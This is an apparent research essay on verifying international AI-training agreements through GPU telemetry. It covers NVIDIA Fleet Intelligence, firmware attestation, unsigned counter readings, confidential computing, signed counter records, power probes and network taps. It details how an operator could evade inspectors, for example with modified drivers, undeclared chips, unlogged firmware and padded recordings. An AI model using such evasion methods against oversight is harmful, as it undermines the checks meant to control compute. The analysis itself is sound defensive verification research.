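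In December 2025, NVIDIA announced monitoring software that sends readings from a customer's GPUs to a service run by NVIDIA. The operator would not control the copy of the database that NVIDIA keeps. The software is optional, and customers install it themselves. NVIDIA said that the software could read measurements but not change a GPU's settings, and that its GPUs contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

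Much of the press interest concerned smuggling, because the software can help show where a GPU is. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that the software may be less useful against smugglers because customers can choose not to install it. An operator with something to hide from an inspector would likewise have no reason to install it, so an agreement would have to require the software and set consequences for leaving it out.

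NVIDIA released Fleet Intelligence to all its data-centre customers in May 2026, after offering what appears to be an early version under the name NVIDIA GPU Health. According to NVIDIA, GPU owners, data-centre operators and cloud tenants can use the service free of charge.

#### What the agent collects

The agent is a program on each server that gathers readings and sends them to NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists tensor, SM and memory activity, occupancy, and PCIe and NVLink traffic in each direction. It also lists clock speeds, power, memory in use and total energy since the driver last started. Most of the readings come from DCGM, so they have DCGM's definitions and limits on detail.

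The agent also records each GPU's serial number and firmware version, the driver version, the time the server last started, and the server's public internet address. These details would help an inspector match readings to particular chips and account for restarts. NVIDIA's list includes no record of individual kernels or matrix shapes, so Fleet Intelligence could supply the counter readings for a cross-check but not the trace, which would still have to come from the operator.

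The operator still controls the agent. It runs on the host as a background service, and the commands in NVIDIA's usage guide let an administrator stop it, turn off some of its measurements or end its connection to NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence Agent* page says the agent is open source and sends data from a database on the host. Customers can read the code to check what the agent collects, but this doesn't prove to NVIDIA or an inspector that a given server is running the published version.

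#### What the service attests

Fleet Intelligence does verify one thing with a signature made on the chip, the GPU's firmware and configuration. The agent collects measurements of both from the GPU, which signs them with a key that NVIDIA can recognise. NVIDIA's attestation service compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA creates when it builds the firmware, then returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily, and customers can also request it at any time.

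The signed measurements and the tensor readings travel from the same server to the same company, but only the measurements have a signature. If someone altered a measurement on the way, its signature would no longer match, while a false tensor reading could arrive looking like any other. A pass shows that the GPU had approved firmware at the time of the check, but not that the driver, DCGM and the agent forwarded the counters' true values.

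The check also covers only some GPUs. At its general release, Fleet Intelligence could monitor Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but could attest only Blackwell and Vera Rubin. An inspector of an H100 (Hopper) cluster would therefore get the readings without the firmware check. According to NVIDIA's installation page for the agent, this form of attestation applies to systems outside confidential-computing mode, a setting that protects data on the GPU from the host.

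#### Changes since the announcement

Version 1.5 of NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* let customers request an inventory report as a PDF with NVIDIA's digital signature, according to the release notes. An inspector can use that signature to check that nobody edited the report after NVIDIA issued it. The signature covers a list of equipment rather than a month of tensor readings, and NVIDIA adds it only after the data have left the operator's servers.

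Version 1.6 made all the service's data, including the measurements, available through a programming interface. With the customer's permission, an inspector could download readings from NVIDIA instead of accepting a file from the operator. The operator could then no longer change last month's readings in its own database and present them as the originals. It would still control the software that sent the readings to NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* gives a default retention period of 365 days that customers can change, so the operator could also have chosen how long NVIDIA keeps the readings.

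Several corrections in the release notes show that records can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with them. Version 1.3 fixed duplicate serial numbers for GB200 GPUs, which could have confused an inspector counting chips. Before version 1.4, a server sent no initial equipment record if NVML couldn't detect one of its GPUs. The agent now reports the GPUs that NVML can detect, so the inspector needs a separate list of installed chips to notice any that are missing.

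Missing servers could matter more than small errors in the readings. A chart added in version 1.8 shows what share of machines were online over the previous ten days. If 2% of a cluster of 10,000 H100s sent nothing for those ten days, those 200 GPUs could have done about 6.8 × 10²² operations at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. That is enough for nearly five training runs of the 8-billion-parameter model used as a comparison earlier. Version 1.7 lets customers automatically remove long-absent machines from the service, but it records the removals and still includes the machines in inventory and error reports.

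More recent versions can also collect data out-of-band. The notes for version 1.8 mention a collector for data on the health of GPU firmware components, and those for version 1.9 refer to servers with both kinds of agent. It is unclear from the notes whether the out-of-band collector gathers tensor activity. If it did, NVIDIA could compare readings from the host with those from the management controller before an inspector saw either, but the operator would still administer both the host and the controller.

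## Whether counter readings can be authenticated

If the GPU signed each reading, the operator could still delete readings but could not change them undetected, even if they administered every computer the readings pass through. Recent NVIDIA GPUs already have a suitable signing key, which they use for attestation, the firmware check that Fleet Intelligence runs once a day.

### How a GPU attests to its firmware

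NVIDIA publishes few details of the process. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced it together on an H100, partly by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and the chip. Adapted to an inspection, it would work as follows:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the chip and issues a certificate that identifies the chip as a genuine NVIDIA GPU.
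2. When the GPU starts, it calculates a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the firmware it loads. It mixes fingerprints with its secret to produce a second key, the attestation key.
3. The inspector sends a challenge, a random number that nobody has used before.
4. The GPU replies with a report tied to that challenge. The report has 64 records, each with the fingerprint of a component such as a piece of firmware, and the GPU signs it with the attestation key.
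5. The inspector checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with reference values that NVIDIA publishes.

An outline on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, also starts with the random number. Without this number, an operator could save a good report, load different firmware and resend the old report.

To check the signature, the inspector needs a chain of five certificates that ends with one from NVIDIA. The GPU supplies two and the driver the other three. Because an operator could alter the driver, the checking software replaces the last certificate with its own copy. It also queries an NVIDIA service to check whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the others.

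### Signed firmware, unsigned readings

Passing attestation confirms the GPU's identity and firmware but not its counter readings. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* describes results such as the driver and firmware versions, whether the fingerprints match the reference values, and whether the report contains the right challenge. None of these results depends on how heavily the GPU has been used.

If an H100 runs at 1,500 MHz with 70% tensor activity for an hour and a modified driver reports 40%, the GPU still passes attestation because its firmware is genuine. If the firmware instead signed a count of 3.78 trillion tensor cycles per SM, the driver couldn't lower it to 2.16 trillion without invalidating the signature.

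The driver version in the results might give an inspector false confidence, because the GPU's fingerprints appear to cover the firmware that ships with the driver, not the driver itself. The driver runs on the host, and evidence about host software has to come from the CPU.

No NVIDIA product appears to sign its counter readings. In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari still listed a signed telemetry channel among the parts a working system would need. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly says that attesting workloads in general needs more research and development.

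The closest existing work signs records of software rather than counter readings. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are using keys in the CPU and GPU to sign a record of the code and data loaded for training. An auditor can then check how a model was made, but the operator can also run other software without making a record. A signed total of tensor cycles would help because it would include the unrecorded work.

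### Confidential computing turns the counters off

Confidential computing protects a customer's program and data from whoever runs the server. The program runs in a virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts, and NVIDIA extends this protection to the GPU. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a remote party can check two signed reports before trusting the system, one on the virtual machine's software and the other on the GPU.

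A virtual machine that contains DCGM and a small program for signing readings looks like a good basis for inspection. The inspector could approve the virtual machine, and the readings would travel from the GPU to the signing program over an encrypted channel, out of reach of the host's operating system. The operator would also have to give up administrator rights inside the virtual machine, because with them it could replace the signing program.

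But NVIDIA disables the performance counters when the protection is fully on, because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing, as Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. The concern is reasonable, since the attacks described earlier recovered a neural network's layers from counters. NVIDIA offers a development mode that keeps the encryption and unblocks the counters, but according to its release notes for Hopper, GPUs started in this mode will fail attestation.

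| GPU mode | Performance counters | Attestation | Protection of readings from the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Available | Firmware check on some GPUs | None |
| Confidential, for development | Available | Fails on Hopper | Encrypted channel |
| Confidential, fully on | Disabled | Can pass | No readings to protect |

An inspector can therefore have counters or a protected route for them, but not both on a GPU that passes attestation. Collecting readings through the management controller probably wouldn't help, because in confidential mode the GPU gives that controller only basic information about the card's health. The white paper covers only Hopper and Blackwell, so an inspector of Rubin GPUs would have to check whether the same restrictions apply.

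Operators also have fewer reasons than before to leave confidential mode off. In NVIDIA's tests on a Blackwell Ultra server, the mode had little effect on the speed of steady inference. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe modes that cover up to eight Hopper or Blackwell GPUs in one virtual machine, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says the protection doesn't yet extend to work on several GPUs. Eight GPUs are enough to serve a 70-billion-parameter model but far too few for a large training run. An honest operator might turn the protection on for its customers' benefit, which would leave the inspector with no counter readings.

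CPU makers have handled the same choice in different ways. *TEEcorrelate* (Weissteiner, Rauscher and colleagues) explains that Intel restricts access to counters for protected programs, which makes it harder to balance load and detect unusual behaviour. AMD lets the host read them, which exposes the programs to attack. *TEEcorrelate* proposes a defence that preserves some of the information in the counters. NVIDIA could perhaps do something similar by letting approved firmware read the counters in confidential mode and release only signed, less detailed figures.

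### How much detail to release

The right level of detail depends on which part of the cross-check the inspector wants to do.

| Signed tensor reading | What an inspector could learn | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One-second averages | Rhythm of long training steps, sudden changes in load | Individual kernels and decode steps |
| Hourly averages | Busy and quiet times of day | Length of a training step, short bursts |
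| Monthly total | Upper limit on tensor operations | When the work took place |

Even one-second readings can reveal details of a training run. In the earlier example of training on 64 H100s, each step took at least 26.5 seconds at full speed. A rival who saw the step time in the readings and knew the number of GPUs could calculate that each step used about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations. Dividing by six gives the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens per step. The rival would need a good guess at one of these numbers to work out the other.

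A monthly total would hide the rhythm and still support the cap on operations, but the inspector would lose the benefit of shorter windows. In the four-class example, shorter windows cut the largest possible share of training from 36% to zero.

If the operator releases one-second readings a month late, competitors can't use them to follow current demand or spot preparations for a new model, but they can still see the length of each training step. The delay also gives a dishonest operator an extra month before anyone can detect a violation.

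The detailed readings could instead stay on the operator's site. The GPU would sign them as it made them, the operator would store them, and the inspector would receive only the totals. Later, the inspector could choose a few hours at random and compare those readings with the trace on a computer that both sides secured. Because the GPU had already signed the readings, the operator couldn't revise them after learning which hours the inspector chose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a similar procedure for logs of AI work. That test could run on a small "trusted cluster" or under confidential computing, with its result limited to a few bits so that little else leaks.

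### What a signed record needs

Rahman and Tajdari set three conditions for authenticating counter readings. The monitoring program must read the counters through a route that the operator can't tamper with. A key rooted in the hardware must sign the readings, with a challenge to prevent replay. And the inspector must be able to confirm that the monitoring program itself is genuine.

A record that met these conditions might look like the following invented example. The chip makes one record an hour and runs at 1,500 MHz.

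| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | GPU 7214 | Match the record to the list of chips |
| Firmware fingerprint | Approved version | Show which code read the counters |
| Challenge | Today's random number | Show that the record is new |
| Sequence number | 43 | Reveal missing records |
| Elapsed cycles so far | 232.2 trillion | Give the total to divide by |
| Tensor cycles so far, average per SM | 92.9 trillion | Measure tensor activity |

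Running totals make missing records less damaging. Suppose record 42 never arrives and record 41 shows 221.4 trillion elapsed cycles and 88.6 trillion tensor cycles. The inspector can subtract these totals from those in record 43 to find that tensor activity averaged 40% over the two hours between the records, but can't tell how it was divided between those hours.

The totals must carry over when the server restarts, but NVIDIA's current totals reset. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests keeping a count of signed certificates in storage whose value can only increase, for example by burning fuses on the chip. The same kind of storage could hold the sequence number.

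The operator might also run the GPU for a while with other firmware that kept no records. To the inspector, this would look the same as switching the GPU off. The report's suggestions include another counter that goes up on every clock cycle that the GPU runs without properly signed firmware, and attestation requests at unpredictable times.

All of this applies only to chips the inspector knows about. An operator with 10,200 GPUs could declare 10,000, and the other 200 would never receive a challenge. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends counting the chips in person, checking their unique identifiers and comparing the data centre's power draw with what is expected. At 700 watts each, 200 hidden H100s would add 140 kilowatts to the 7 megawatts that the declared GPUs could draw. The inspector would have to predict consumption to within 2% to notice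 the hidden chips from power draw alone.

### Trusting a chip that the operator owns

The most obvious objection is that the operator can physically attack the chip in a laboratory. NVIDIA designed confidential computing to protect customers from software attacks and basic physical ones, such as attaching a device that reads the traffic between GPU and host. NVIDIA's white paper excludes sophisticated physical attacks from that protection, and a government that wanted to hide a training run might well be able to carry them out. Security researchers have broken similar protections from several large chip makers, sometimes on small budgets.

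An inspector checking an agreement about large-scale training doesn't need every chip to be tamper-proof. Each GPU has its own key, so an operator who extracted one key could forge records only for that GPU. To hide a large run this way, the operator would have to alter hundreds or thousands of chips without leaving marks. If the operator had altered 200 of 10,000 chips, and close examination always detected tampering, an inspector who examined about 150 chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip.

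Seals and cameras could make such tampering harder to hide. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but they expect doing this to a large share of a data centre's chips would be difficult to conceal. Their argument doesn't apply to a flaw that the operator can exploit through software, because the same method might work on every chip.

Relying on NVIDIA is a harder problem between rival countries. NVIDIA issues the certificates, publishes the reference values and decides which certificates to revoke. If the US government could compel NVIDIA to approve false firmware, a Chinese inspector would have little reason to trust signed readings from an American data centre.

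Outsiders can check only part of the system. When Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers in confidential mode, nearly all returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. They couldn't tell what most of the registers were for, because NVIDIA doesn't document them, and they called on the company to explain.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that countries could take apart randomly chosen chips and compare them with the disclosed design, which would require NVIDIA to share closely guarded information. Petrie and Aarne would instead put the checks on a separate, much simpler processor with an open design. Three such processors from different manufacturers could do the same calculation, and the majority result would be used, so no single manufacturer could falsify it.

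Firmware can also contain accidental flaws. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 encrypted the contents of commands between the driver and one of its internal processors but left some of the surrounding information exposed. A malicious host might be able to reorder, repeat or omit commands. If counter readings travelled this way, the sequence number inside each signed record would help reveal the interference.

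NVIDIA can correct many firmware flaws with an update, and attestation lets an inspector see which GPUs have it. But a flaw in the circuits or in the chip's permanent start-up code usually can't be fixed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. If an agreement relied entirely on signed readings, it could therefore be very expensive to restore after such a flaw was found.

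### The place of counters in verification proposals

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements would have the chip certify more than its counter readings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes an on-chip method in which system software that the operator can't replace would issue certificates identifying the code, data and model that produced a result. Each certificate could also record the GPU-hours used. If the certificates accounted for only 90% of the available GPU-hours, the inspector would ask about the rest.

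The report credits a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit for some of these ideas, including secure storage on the chip and checking that a re-run reproduces values the chip logged. Such certificates could provide information that counters can't, such as which model was running. But producing them would be much more complicated than signing a count of tensor cycles, because the software would have to recognise models and data that an operator may have disguised, which is an unsolved problem.

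*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a "guarantee processor" to AI chips, inside an enclosure that protects against tampering. Petrie and Aarne list five possible sources of data for this processor: hardware counters, the contents of the GPU's memory, the kernels sent to the GPU, its network traffic and its power use. They favour combining independent sources, so that an operator would have to falsify all of them.

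A guarantee processor could do the whole cross-check on site. It would receive the counter readings and the trace, calculate the readings the trace implies, and sign a statement saying whether the two sets agree. The inspector would see only the statement. This would protect confidentiality better than coarse readings do, provided the processor gets its readings by a route the operator can't alter.

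Petrie and Aarne estimate that new chips with such a processor built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in leading AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. Even if a manufacturer had started when they wrote, in April 2025, the new chips would not displace the older ones until some point between about the beginning of 2029 and early 2033. Equipment added to existing servers could arrive sooner. One option is to replace the server's management controller, but the controller isn't on the main route for the GPU's data, so an attacker might be able to feed it false readings more easily.

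Countries would also have to trust the devices. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) lists building that trust as one of the non-technical prerequisites for using them in international governance.

Researchers writing in 2026 disagree about whether to make the chip's own readings trustworthy or avoid relying on them. Rahman and Tajdari take the first approach, arguing that their classifier turns a machine-learning problem into a hardware security problem. They suggest adding DCGM's tensor and NVLink readings, along with power measurements from the wall or rack. Gargiulo and Kulp agree that chips need a tamper-resistant way to report readings, but point out that improving the classifier can't help if the operator forges its input, so they measure current from outside the GPU.

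Monfared and colleagues time the GPU's responses to challenges, which requires neither the chip's readings nor extra sensors. Besides the calculations described earlier, they propose loading a large set of data into the GPU's memory and later requesting parts of it. If another program has pushed the data out, the GPU has to fetch it again and responds late. They haven't measured how often the method would raise false alarms or miss hidden work.

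### Meters and taps that the inspector installs

An inspector who owns the measuring device doesn't have to trust the GPU's driver, firmware or maker. The inspector can also add such devices to chips already in use and choose a supplier that both countries accept. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes these as the main advantages over security features inside the chip. To fool a power probe, an operator must change the workload itself, and the disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training considerably.

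The operator still has to trust the device, which could be a cover for spying or sabotage. Both sides could agree on a simple, open design and take apart a random sample to check that nobody has added anything. The inspector needs seals or regular visits to make sure the operator hasn't bypassed the device.

A power meter adds an independent check on signed readings. If the counters show an idle GPU while the meter shows it drawing 600 watts, one of them is wrong or the GPU is doing work that the counters don't cover. The tensor counter also removes much of the uncertainty in estimating operations from power draw.

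The probe used by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Kimpson detects only changes in current, at frequencies above 34 Hz. It can pick up the pattern of a workload but can't measure a steady current, so an inspector who wants a month's total energy would need an ordinary power meter as well.

Signed counters could also protect the recordings that Kimpson's check depends on. The inspector makes these recordings on the operator's own GPU, and Kimpson showed that adding 90 seconds of training to them could prevent the check from detecting one form of hidden training. If the operator added the training while the inspector was recording decode, signed one-second readings would show tensor activity of about 60% instead of the expected 15%, using the earlier example figures. An operator could avoid this discrepancy by adding the training during the prefill recording, because training and prefill have similar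 tensor activity.

Network taps record the data that passes between servers or chips, which could include the kernels sent to a GPU. An inspector could run some of these kernels on a trusted machine to see what they do. The tap data is far more detailed than counter readings, and it would come from a source other than the operator's trace. Nobody has yet worked out how to use it to confirm that a cluster ran only the declared program.

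Taps would also collect so much data that they would have to keep only a random sample or analyse it as it arrived. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts traffic between servers at around 100 gigabytes a second for each tap, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Traffic between GPUs in the same server can be ten times faster, and it runs through NVIDIA's proprietary links, so tapping it would mean redesigning some of the most advanced parts of the server. The NVLink counters may be the only practical source of data on that traffic.

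Confidential computing interferes with taps as well as counters. On Blackwell, it encrypts traffic over both PCIe and NVLink, but NVLink traffic stays unencrypted on Hopper systems with eight protected GPUs. The inspector's equipment would need the keys to read encrypted traffic, and the operator might agree to release them only to a machine that the operator supervises.

Encryption usually hides the contents of a message but not its size or timing. In the earlier example, eight servers combined their gradients after each training step, and each server sent about 250 gigabytes to the others. A network tap could detect those bursts even if they were encrypted. If the operator had declared that the eight servers each answered users independently, it would need to explain the traffic, whatever the counters showed.

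The cost of measuring power depends on how much detail the inspector wants. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs would need 10,000 probes to monitor each GPU separately, or 1,250 meters to monitor each eight-GPU server. With only a meter on each server, the inspector couldn't tell whether one GPU was working at full power or several were lightly loaded. Signed counter readings would supply that detail, and the meter would limit how inaccurate those readings could be.
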